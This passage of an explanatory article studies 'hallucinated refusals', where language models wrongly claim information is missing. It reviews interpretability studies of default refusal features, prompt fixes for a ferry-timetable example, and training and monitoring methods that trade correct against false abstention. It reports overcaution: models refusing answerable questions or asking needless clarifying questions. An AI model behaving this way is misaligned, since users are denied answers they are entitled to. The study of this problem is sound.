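Their editing experiment provides better evidence that errors persist. The researchers changed a claim partway through a trace and let the model continue. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of them reversed the made-up outcome. Edits near the start had more influence than later ones. When the model rejected a correction, it often introduced new errors later. Even when it accepted one, other errors could remain and leave the answer wrong.

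Doubts about missing information don't seem to persist so reliably. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) examined what reasoning models write when a question lacks a necessary fact. The models generally mentioned the gap within the first quarter of the trace. Many then kept reasoning and answered anyway, although the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain and stop reasoning in that case. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* takes its title from this pattern.

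If a model often abandons a correct suspicion that information is missing before the end of its trace, it would probably abandon a false one even more often, because it can find the supposedly missing fact by rereading the question. This makes the explanation less plausible for reasoning models. It could still apply to ordinary chat models given a reasoning prompt, because they have had less training in continuing until they reach an answer.

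One could test the explanation on existing traces of answerable questions by comparing how often the model refused when it wrongly doubted early on that it had enough information with how often it refused when it did not. If it refused no more often after an early doubt, the doubt did not lead to refusal. A higher refusal rate would be consistent with the explanation but would not prove it, because a difficult question could cause both the doubt and the refusal.

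### The model fails to switch off a default refusal

The last explanation concerns what happens inside the model before it writes anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into millions of "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features is active when the model says that it can't answer or lacks information. These features appear to be on by default whenever a user asks something, and the model answers only if features representing familiar people or topics suppress them.

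The researchers compared two questions that differed only in the surname. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar to the model, the "can't answer" features stayed active, and the output was an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for a known answer suppressed the refusal, and the output was "Basketball".

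The researchers then weakened the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Jordan. The model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". "Underspecified" is very close to a hallucinated refusal, because the question was clear and the model had just shown it could answer it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in smaller open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. Some features were active almost only on known entities, such as the film "12 Angry Men", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the invented title "20 Angry Men".

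To see whether these features cause refusals, the researchers used steering, which adds a feature's direction d to the model's internal state x:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the steering strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost every time, and removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

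These experiments are the best evidence that a specific internal process can make a model deny knowledge it has, but they required unusually strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues set α to about twice the normal size of the internal state. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they had found only part of the process.

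Neither study tested whether a reasoning prompt affects these features. Both used direct factual questions, and the ones about Batkin and Jordan asked for a one-word answer. Reasoning could plausibly interfere with the suppression because it puts text between the familiar name and the answer. Phrases in that text such as "first, find the relevant passage" might reactivate the "can't answer" features. Checking this would require measuring the features at each step of a reasoning trace, which is possible with open models.

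It is also unclear how this process would apply when the prompt supplies the facts, as in the ferry question, which requires no knowledge of Harwick. But Harwick is an invented place, and an unfamiliar name could encourage a refusal even when the prompt gives the necessary times. Ling and colleagues' models abstained more often on questions built from nonsensical facts, but those questions were also harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strange words. A fairer test would replace "Harwick" with "Dover" and change nothing else. If the false-abstention rate stays the same over many such pairs, unfamiliar names are not the cause.

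Low attention to a detail may also be a result of the model treating it as unknown, rather than the cause. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, later parts of the model attended less to the entity's name, even for known entities. Li and colleagues only measured attention, so their results don't show whether low attention leads the model to treat a detail as unknown or follows from it.

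### Testing whether the trace causes the refusal

Reading the trace can't settle which explanation is right, because a trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' arithmetic examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to produce a step that would lead to it. A sentence such as "the crossing time is not given" could similarly be a justification for a refusal that was already likely. To find out, researchers need to change the trace and see whether the outcome changes.

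The simplest experiment is to hold a reasoning trace fixed and generate the final answer many times. An earlier study of harmful requests did this with reasoning models and found that the outcome varied much less once the trace was fixed. Nobody has published the same test for false claims of missing information.

Suppose a model sometimes refuses the ferry question and sometimes answers it. A tester collects 10 traces, cuts each one off before it announces a conclusion, and generates 20 final answers from each. Cutting off the conclusion is important, because a trace that ends with "I should ask for the passage" will obviously lead to a refusal. If pᵢ is the refusal rate for trace i and p is the overall rate, then

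Share of variation due to the trace = 1 − average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

In a hypothetical example, four of ten traces each lead to 19 refusals out of 20, and the other six each lead to one. The overall refusal rate is 41%, so p(1 − p) is 0.242. For every trace, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.0475, so the share of the variance in refusals explained by the trace is 1 − 0.0475/0.242, or about 80%. If the trace made no difference, random variation alone would still produce a share of about 5%.

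A high share means that the words in the trace largely determine whether the model refuses. Every run uses the same prompt and settings, so the differences between traces come from random word choice. But this does not show that the reasoning instruction caused the refusals, since a prompt can make some kinds of trace more likely. To separate the instruction's direct effect from the trace's effect, the tester can keep the trace and delete "Let's think step by step" from the prompt. If the model then stops refusing, the instruction was still affecting the answer directly, and if it continues to refuse, the trace is enough to produce the refusal without the instruction.

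The next experiment is to remove the sentence that first claims something is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues find this sentence by splitting each trace into sentences, having another language model label whether each one mentions missing information, and taking the first that does. For answerable questions, the labels would also have to distinguish a false claim from a doubt that the model resolves immediately, as in "Is the crossing time given? Yes, 35 minutes."

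Deleting only the false claim may have little effect, because later sentences often repeat or depend on it. A better edit is to cut the trace just before the claim and let the model continue from there. Trying several versions of this edit helps to separate the explanations.

| Change to the trace | If the model now answers | If the model still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it before the false claim and continue | The claim was probably a chance error that led to the refusal | The prompt or the earlier reasoning probably keeps producing the claim |
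| Replace the claim with the correct fact and continue | The model can use the fact once the trace states it | Something other than the missing detail is driving the refusal |
| Cut it before an unrelated sentence and continue | Restarting the trace is enough to change the result | The effect of the first edit is not just a result of restarting |

The tester should repeat each edit many times, because a model may avoid the false claim on one attempt and make it on the next. If the claim almost always returns, that suggests the cause is the wording of the prompt or the model's internal features. If it rarely returns, that is consistent with the model making an early mistake and then relying on it in later steps.

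The tester can also try the opposite edit by taking a trace that led to "14:45", inserting "The crossing time is not given" near the start, and letting the model continue. Lu and colleagues similarly inserted factual errors into correct traces, and the models sometimes dropped the error later and still answered correctly. If models usually recover from the inserted sentence in the ferry question, then an early false claim is not enough to cause a refusal.

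## Changing the prompt: what to try and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to delete the reasoning instruction. If that stops the false refusals, the tester doesn't have to work out which of the five explanations was right. The other remedies keep the instruction and range from small edits to a second call to the model. After any change, the tester should rerun both the answerable and the unanswerable questions.

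### Deciding whether to ask for reasoning

Deleting the instruction does little harm if it wasn't improving the answers. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct prompts from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. In their own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

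These results suggest keeping the step-by-step instruction for calculations and formal deductions, and trying to remove it when the model only has to find a fact in a passage. The results come from older models, though, and many newer ones write out their reasoning without being told to, so the instruction probably adds less now.

A step-by-step prompt can also raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton report, tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, running each question 25 times per prompt. "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of the five chat models, from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the report counted only questions that a model got right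 in all 25 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three got worse. The largest drop was 17.2%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Requiring 25 correct answers out of 25 is a strict standard. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time will pass only 78% of the time (0.99²⁵), so occasional errors could explain much of the drop. The report also covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether any of the additional failures were refusals.

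For the three reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction changed average accuracy by about 3% in either direction and made replies take 20% to 80% longer. There is usually little reason to keep it for such models. Chat models took 35% to 600% longer to reply with the instruction.

Meincke and colleagues also found that many chat models reasoned briefly when given only the question, and that forbidding any explanation could reduce accuracy. It is therefore better to try the question alone before a prompt that forbids explanation. Either change could also make the model overlook more cases where information really is missing, since the reasoning prompt in Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests increased correct abstentions as well as false ones.

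### Small edits to the prompt

**An exit option such as "Unknown" is worth removing if every question has an answer**, as when a model sorts support tickets into fixed categories, because it can only cause false abstentions. Rewording the option probably won't help, since the models abstained about as often when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know". The option should stay if users sometimes leave out necessary facts, so that the model can report the gap.

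**Marking the supplied material.** A model may generate a request for "the passage" because it hasn't matched that phrase to the text in the prompt. The prompt can put the text under a heading, mark where it ends, and refer to it by the same name throughout. A template should mention a passage only when there is one. This remedy is plausible but untested.

The label should also make clear whether the material is complete. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinated refusals by models that received a few example rows from a table. The models treated those rows as the whole table and rejected valid chart requests because a value was absent from the examples. The researchers added a rule that examples are "illustrative, not exhaustive", but did not test that rule separately.

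Clear labels might make models overconfident on unanswerable questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that ten older models asked even fewer clarifying questions when the prompt included retrieved passages, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper suggests that the passages signal that the question is answerable. A prominent heading could strengthen that signal, so the test should include passages that are on topic but lack the necessary fact.

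The prompt can tell the model to **copy the relevant sentences before it says that something is missing**. If the model has lost track of the prompt during a long trace, this puts "the crossing takes 35 minutes" right next to the answer. It could also interrupt a false doubt that arises early in the trace. This remedy is untested too.

The instruction should be to quote every sentence that bears on the question, because the answer may depend on more than one sentence, as with Bob's birthplace. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the prompt. On unanswerable questions, the main risk is that the model treats a sentence on the right topic as an answer.

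### Asking for the most likely answer

If a model has worked out an answer but is too cautious to commit to it, asking what is most likely may help. The best evidence comes from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), a psychology experiment in which models read stories about social blunders. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The researchers asked the models whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

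The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story left this unclear. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer for all 15 stories.

"Didn't know" was always the expected answer, so a model could have succeeded by always choosing it. To check, the researchers wrote new stories with different kinds of remark. GPT-4 remained unsure in 6 of 90 replies when the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, 17 when it suggested that they did, and 42 when it gave no hint, so it could still abstain under the "more likely" wording. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B always chose an answer, even without a hint. The wording can thus make some models guess, and a good way to find out which is to test them on questions where neither answer is more likely.

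This evidence is only partly relevant to hallucinated refusals. The story about Jill never states what Lisa knew, so answering "it is unclear" is overcautious rather than plainly false. The tests date from 2023 and did not use a reasoning prompt. The new wording also changes the question, which is reasonable when the answer requires judgement but odd for simple arithmetic, such as adding 35 minutes to 14:10.

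Asking the model to state its assumptions is also sensible, because models rarely do so unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the 471 answers to the incomplete versions, only 27 (5.7%) named the assumed subject or noted that something was missing. Stating an assumption lets the user catch a wrong guess but doesn't make the guess more likely to be right.

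### When the model should ask a question

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, list four conditions under which a clarifying question is ideal:

- The model's direct answer would have been wrong.
- The question is relevant, and the user can answer it.
- The model could not get the right answer without the user's help.
- The model knows enough to answer once the user has replied.

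"Please provide the passage" fails the first three in the ferry case. The wording of a question matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on programming tasks, warns that a generic request such as "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the model little guidance, while the user may not be able to answer a highly technical one.

Many models ask for clarification too rarely. Sadi and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses before scoring any replies, found that the models they tested asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B asked about only 1.6% to 2.0% of vague requests, although two human annotators thought at least 96% of a sample needed clarification.

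In the same preregistered study, the models answered 98.3% of the complete questions. Nine of the 12 abstentions were on questions that referred to answer options missing from the prompt. Excluding those faulty questions, the models abstained on 3 of 640 prompts, or about 0.5%. The researchers had switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so this baseline shows how rare false abstention can be without a reasoning prompt, but not what adding one would do.

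Other models ask for clarification when they don't need to. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini asked mostly on harder items, but it had answered 71% of those items correctly when it did not ask.

The best evidence on excessive questions comes from AI agents. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from workplace, programming and tool-use tasks, and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions. A language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8% to 22% for the other four models. Every task lacked some information, so these figures don't show how often models ask for more when nothing is missing.

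The study's closest equivalent to complete tasks is a set of 15 in which agents could reliably work out the missing detail. On these tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 58% of trials with the standard prompt, 61% when it alternated written thoughts with actions, and 88% when it had to plan first. Writing down its thoughts made little difference, but planning seems to have prompted many unnecessary questions. Fifteen tasks are too few for a firm finding, but the result is a reason to test planning instructions separately.

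**You can tell the model how disruptive an interruption would be.** Pu and colleagues added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt and ran 300 trials with each note. When the agent could not ask questions, it passed an average of 39.3% of a task's checks.

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer, "do not guess" | 266 | 25.6 points |
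| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Adding a note that urged the model not to guess led it to ask 80 more questions but raised its score by only 2.3 points. The "very busy" note led to 62 fewer questions but lowered the score by 6.6 points, so some of the questions it prevented would have been useful. A note like the "very busy" one suits a model that asks too many questions, but the tester should check that the model still asks about essential facts.

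**A prompt can give rules for asking instead of a blanket instruction.** Dutta and colleagues compared three prompts for GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who had a particular meaning in mind. The first three columns of figures are averages per conversation. Irrelevant questions count for less early in the conversation.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
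|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Always clarify, never assume | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Eight rules for when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The "always clarify" prompt also more than doubled conversation length and lowered final accuracy from 63.5% to 59.8%. All three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, yet GPT-5.4 asked almost no irrelevant questions when it had no guidance on clarifying. This is some evidence that a reasoning instruction does not by itself cause needless questions, at least in this model.

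Under the rules, the model should not ask about anything the request states or implies, should follow ordinary conventions, and should accept each answer as final. It should also ask everything at once, which conflicts with Pu and colleagues' view that compound questions are a fault. This interrupts the user less, but users may overlook part of a long question.

The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers developed the rules from conversations on the same three question sets they used for testing. They also tested only ambiguous requests, and the prompt begins by telling the model that its queries are ambiguous. A version for general use should omit that statement. It would be false for most requests, and Wagner's pilot suggests that telling a model to look for faults makes it find them in sound questions.

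### A second pass that must name the gap

The most intrusive remedy is to send a follow-up whenever the model abstains, telling it to either name the specific missing item or answer. If it names an item, a person or program can look for that item in the prompt. The follow-up could help when the first refusal came from vague caution or a chance error. This remedy is untested, and it adds a delay each time the model abstains.

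The prompt needs careful wording, because asking "Is anything missing?" encourages the model to find something. When Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, at least four called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. The same models hardly ever asked for clarification when they simply had to answer. Asking a model why it abstained is no better, since the models Ling and colleagues tested nearly always gave a problem with the question as the reason.

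A model may also name a gap that doesn't exist. Baan and colleagues tested a different kind of second pass, in which a model reads ten of its own draft answers, then decides whether to answer, ask or abstain. When the drafts contradicted each other, models sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain the disagreement. For example, if the drafts named different actors for one role, a model might claim there were several adaptations of the film.

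This method raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points with the best version of the prompt for each model and a further check before the final answer. But that figure leaves out the questions on which the models abstained. In the paper's other results, depending on the model, 9% to 32% of the questions it declined in the first round were ones it had answered correctly without the method. The models also often asked for clarification unnecessarily, since 36% to 45% of the questions they wanted clarified were not ambiguous according to the dataset.

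Any second pass that requires an answer can also undo correct abstentions. In the earlier worked example, the reasoning prompt produced 36 false abstentions and 120 correct ones. If a second pass turned a third of each into answers, it would restore at most 12 correct answers and create 40 unfounded ones.

### One prompt before and after

The following revision is an illustration, not a tested recipe. The original prompt contains several features that could encourage a false refusal:

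> Use the passage to answer the question. Think step by step, list every point you consider, and check whether any information is missing. The ferry leaves Harwick at 14:10 and the crossing takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive? Reply with a time or "Cannot be determined".

A revised version might read:

> TIMETABLE
> The ferry leaves Harwick at 14:10 and the crossing takes 35 minutes.
> END OF TIMETABLE
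>
> When does the ferry arrive? Reply with the arrival time. If the timetable does not settle this, copy every sentence that bears on the question, then ask for the specific fact you still need.

The revision drops the request to look for missing information. It also drops the reasoning instruction, because the sum is trivial. The text now has a name and a clear end, so "the passage" can't refer to anything else. The revision removes "Cannot be determined" but still lets the model report a gap, because real users will sometimes leave out the crossing time. When it reports one, the model must quote the text and ask for something specific. The revision doesn't ask for the "most likely" time, because the answer doesn't depend on judgement.

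The tester should run both prompts many times on this question and on the version without the crossing time. If the revised prompt produces a definite time for both versions, it has replaced a false refusal with a guess. If it answers the complete question correctly and reports the missing time in the other, restoring the old features one at a time will show which of them caused the problem.

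## Training and monitoring methods, and their effect on answerable questions

Someone who controls the model and not just the prompt can also train it to abstain differently or monitor it while it reasons. Most published methods try to prevent invented answers to unanswerable questions by making models abstain more. Such methods could make hallucinated refusals more common, so the most relevant result for each is its measured effect on answerable questions.

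### What different scores reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the paper's hypothetical example, Model A says when it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure, and it scores higher because some of its guesses are right.

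A model that maximizes its expected score will answer a question only if the expected score for answering is higher than the score for abstaining. The expected score for answering can be calculated from the scoring rule and the chance that the model's answer would be correct.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Expected score for answering | When the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | p | Always |
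| 1 / −1 / 0 | 2p − 1 | If p is above 50% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | p | If p is above 80% |
| 1 / 0 / 1 | p | Never, unless it is certain |

The first row is the usual rule, which rewards guessing. The third rewards abstaining too much. A model that would be right three times out of four earns an average of 0.75 by answering and 0.8 by abstaining, so it scores higher by withholding all of those answers.

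OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, gives a real example from SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. The older model is more accurate, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for the newer one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) proposes a rule like the one in the second row.

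*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) doesn't need to set a reward for abstention. The model gives an answer and states its confidence. Its reward is the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the confidence and the result. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence and −0.4 if it states 100%. Since the user still gets an answer, this reward gives the model no reason to claim that information is missing.

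The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe explains why models invent answers, but not why they hallucinate refusals. Those refusals more likely come from rewarding abstention too freely, which Ling and colleagues suspect happens in instruction tuning.

### Penalizing false abstention

If developers know which training questions are answerable, they can reward abstention only where it is correct. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. The model first learned to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. It then practised on maths problems, about 70% of them answerable. It wrote several replies to each problem, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

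| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Cannot occur |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", naming what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without naming it correctly | −1 | 0.3 |

A second small model checks whether the reply names the right gap. Replies in the required format also earn one point, whatever they contain.

The −1 matters because the model can't be sure which kind of question it has. Let s be its estimate of the chance that the question is answerable, p its chance of then getting it right, and d the penalty for false abstention. Leaving out the format point, and assuming that the model can name the gap if there is one:

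Expected reward for answering = s × p

Expected reward for abstaining = (1 − s) − s × d

Suppose a question has a 60% chance of being answerable (s), and the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly if it is (p). Answering then has an expected score of 0.3. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, abstaining scores 0.4, so the model should decline even though the question is probably answerable. With a penalty of 1, abstaining scores −0.2, and the model should answer.

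Liang and colleagues trained versions with different penalties, and the results fit this calculation.

| Version | Correct answers to answerable questions | False-abstention rate | Correct-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
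| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Before training, the model said "I don't know" more often to answerable questions than to unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 is far better at telling them apart, and its false-abstention rate rose by only 1.6 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come at the expense of answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. The model in the last row, trained without any unanswerable questions, is a fairer comparison. It answered about 10 points more of the answerable questions correctly than Abstain-R1 did and almost never declined one.

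The extra reward for saying what information is missing did not prevent false abstention either. Abstain-R1, which was trained with that reward, declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, compared with 17.2% for a version trained without it. This is a reason for caution about the second pass suggested earlier, in which a model that abstains must say exactly what is missing.

The penalty also has the side effect of encouraging guesses on hard questions. If the model rates a question as almost certainly answerable but can't find the answer, a wild guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1.

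Developers who cannot train a model can put examples in the prompt, with a similar trade-off. Liang and colleagues gave untrained models five examples, one of them unanswerable. For Qwen2.5 32B, correct abstention rose from 56.9% to 66.2% and false abstention from 11.5% to 15.0%.

### Judging the question before solving it

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* proposes a method called Judge-Then-Solve (JTS), for reasoning models that notice a gap but answer anyway. The model must begin its trace with a short assessment in three parts:

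1. It lists what the question provides and what it asks for.
2. It checks whether anything necessary is missing.
3. It writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE".

After "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem as usual.

The researchers taught two models this format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning. A reply earns one point for following the format and one for being consistent with its own judgement. If it meets both conditions, it also gets 1 for a correct answer or correct abstention, 0 for a wrong answer or missed abstention, and −1 for a false abstention. For failures only, an adjustment of at most 0.1 favours shorter traces when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it should have found the answer.

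They compared JTS with reinforcement learning on the last of these rewards alone, and with prompting the untrained model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The test questions covered maths, history, science and medicine.

| Method | DeepSeek 14B: correct abstention | DeepSeek 14B: false abstention | Qwen3 30B: correct abstention | Qwen3 30B: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
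| Unchanged model | 18.6% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt to check first | 52.7% | 0.4% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 0.6% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| JTS | 88.5% | 7.6% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

The unchanged reasoning models did not decline any answerable questions. The prompt to check first roughly tripled correct abstentions and caused very few false ones, unlike the fault-finding instruction in Wagner's pilot. The results may differ because reasoning models can finish the check before they reply, whereas Wagner's chat models had to reply almost immediately.

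JTS lowered the correct rate on answerable questions from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen, which the paper describes as a mild loss. But this rate appears to cover only the questions that the model answered, since one intermediate version of Qwen had a correct rate of 89.0% while answering just 76.8% of the questions. If so, multiplying the correct rate by the share of questions answered gives the share of all answerable questions that each model got right with JTS, which is about 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Qwen. These are losses of about 12 and 9 points, roughly twice the drops in the published rates.

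Most of the false abstention seems to come from learning the format. After training on the examples alone, DeepSeek declined 11.1% of the answerable questions and Qwen 23.2%. Reinforcement learning lowered these rates to 5.9% and 4.1%, and the adjustment for length raised them slightly. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

Whether JTS is worthwhile depends on how often users leave something out. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the rates for DeepSeek, the model would correctly decline 44 questions and wrongly decline 72 with JTS, compared with 26 and 4 with the prompt to check first. The researchers argue that wrongly declining more questions is acceptable where an unsupported answer could be dangerous, as in medicine. For a timetable assistant, the prompt looks like the better choice.

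### Rewarding a model for stopping once something is missing

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward the model for ending its reasoning soon after it finds a gap. In their method, SURE, n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. On an unanswerable question, a response that mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and stops there gets the full reward of 1. If it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, the reward is 0.625.

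On answerable questions, SURE's formula rewards a model for never raising a false doubt, but once the model has raised one, the formula can favour a false refusal. Suppose the model wrongly writes "the crossing time is not given" in sentence 5. If it abstains at once, it earns 0.5. If it continues to sentence 25, the last term subtracts 0.4, so it earns 0.6 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. Continuing has the higher expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 80%, which is the share of the trace that follows the doubt. This incentive follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test whether it leads to false refusals.

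In three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, SURE training raised correct abstention by an average of 15 or 18 points (the paper gives both figures) and made reasoning traces 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward that subtracted points for every extra token lowered it by 9 points, and rewarding accuracy alone lowered it by 2. SURE's main advantage over an accuracy reward is therefore shorter reasoning.

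Figures in one appendix suggest a larger drop in accuracy. On a set of school maths questions, the three smaller models answered 92% to 95% of the answerable ones correctly partway through training but only 72% to 76% at the end. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points, so the two sets of figures may come from different questions. The drop is still a good reason to test models on answerable questions throughout training and keep an earlier version if accuracy falls.

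The only published false-abstention rate for SURE is 18.4%, for one Qwen model. The paper gives no rate for the same model before training, so we can't tell whether SURE raised or lowered the rate.

### Rewarding clarifying questions

A model can also learn to ask for the missing detail. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced AskBench, a set of conversations in which the user's first message lacks details or contains false claims. They made these messages by altering ordinary exam questions, and they listed each problem the model had to resolve. A second language model plays the user and reveals a detail only when asked.

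Qwen2.5 7B was trained on similar conversations. Before the last turn, the model lost 2 points for giving a final answer and 0.8 for asking a question that addressed nothing on the list. It gained 0.8 if its question covered part of the list and 1 if it covered all of it. On the last turn, it gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost 2 for asking another question.

After the model was trained on when to ask questions, its final accuracy on conversations with missing details rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. It also did better on four sets of complete exam questions, where it had only one turn. Its score on medical exams rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, a surprisingly large gain for this kind of training. The training conversations were partly built from other medical exam questions, which may explain some of that gain.

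The results are less encouraging on the clear everyday tasks in a separate test called IN3. Before training, the model responded directly to all of them. Afterwards it did so for 62.5%, and a version trained on false claims did so for 50%. The researchers describe this as a more conservative bias that developers can adjust. The shift is unsurprising, because every training conversation has a flaw, so the model never practises on complete questions that it should simply answer. It also always loses 2 points for answering straight away.

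The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. Every published rate for the clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that there may have been only eight such tasks. If so, the model asked an unnecessary question in three of them and the other version did so in four.

### Interrupting the model while it reasons

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitor the model's internal state without changing the model. They trained a probe like Wagner's, but on reasoning traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems. The probe uses the output of one layer's attention heads to estimate the probability that the question is unanswerable.

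While the model reasons, the software pauses at natural breaks, such as the word "wait", and averages the probe's estimates so far. If the average exceeds a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the dataset, the software inserts a prompt. The prompt tells the model that there are signs of missing information, forbids unstated assumptions, and instructs it to write "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The software then ends the reasoning early, so that further reasoning doesn't lead the model to answer instead of abstaining.

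On a set of competition maths problems called SUM, the correct-abstention rates of five reasoning models rose from 16.9–54.2% to 60.9–78.2%. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. On easier word problems, it fell by at most 1.9 points.

The guiding prompt seems to cause the loss of accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the early exit, all five models did at least as well on the answerable SUM problems as they had without monitoring. But they abstained correctly much less often, and most of them invented more answers.

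A more aggressive trigger caused a larger drop on answerable problems. The software prompted the model for an answer at each pause and intervened as soon as it output "I don't know". The score of DeepSeek's 14B model on answerable SUM problems fell from 70.4% to 64.4%, compared with 67.9% when the probe was the trigger. Requiring three "I don't know" replies in a row reduced the loss to 4.5 points. A model that outputs "I don't know" halfway through a problem may not have finished working on it, and the intervention can turn that interim answer into a refusal.

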